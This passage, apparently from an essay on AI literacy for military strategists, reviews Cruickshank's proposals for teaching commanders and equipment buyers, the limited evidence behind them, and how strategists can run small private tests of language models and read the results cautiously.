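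Strategists are closest to the commanders and equipment buyers he placed between users and technicians. He thought this group needed a broad understanding of AI and the ability to recognise which problems it could solve, but not hands-on skill. In an Army intelligence course he described, students get an overview of machine learning and see what AI failures look like. They then find a problem in their own work that AI could help with and plan how to use it.

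That exercise, unlike a lecture on neural networks, makes students apply what they have learned to something they already understand. But Cruickshank presented no data on whether graduates make better decisions. The West Point experiment comes closest to such evidence, but it cannot separate the effect of AI courses from everything else that distinguishes cadets.

His view that buyers and commanders don't need hands-on practice also fits the systems he had in mind better than it fits language models. A commander can't easily experiment with a targeting system that a contractor has built into a vehicle, but a strategist can try out a language model in a few minutes without programming. Payne changed his mind about machines and strategy partly by experimenting with language models.

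Of these methods, only testing gives a strategist direct evidence of what a particular model does. But people tend to read too much into small tests. If a model fails a task ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, since a model with that rate would fail all ten tries about one time in twenty. A test with a poor prompt is also weak evidence of what the model could do with a better one. Larger tests can avoid the first problem, but they cost more and usually need a technical partner, as Jensen's team had in Scale AI.

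A strategist without such a partner could still choose a few tasks that an argument depends on, keep them private so that developers cannot train on them, and run each one at least ten times whenever a major new model comes out. The results would show when an assumption had stopped being true, though they would not predict what the next model could do.
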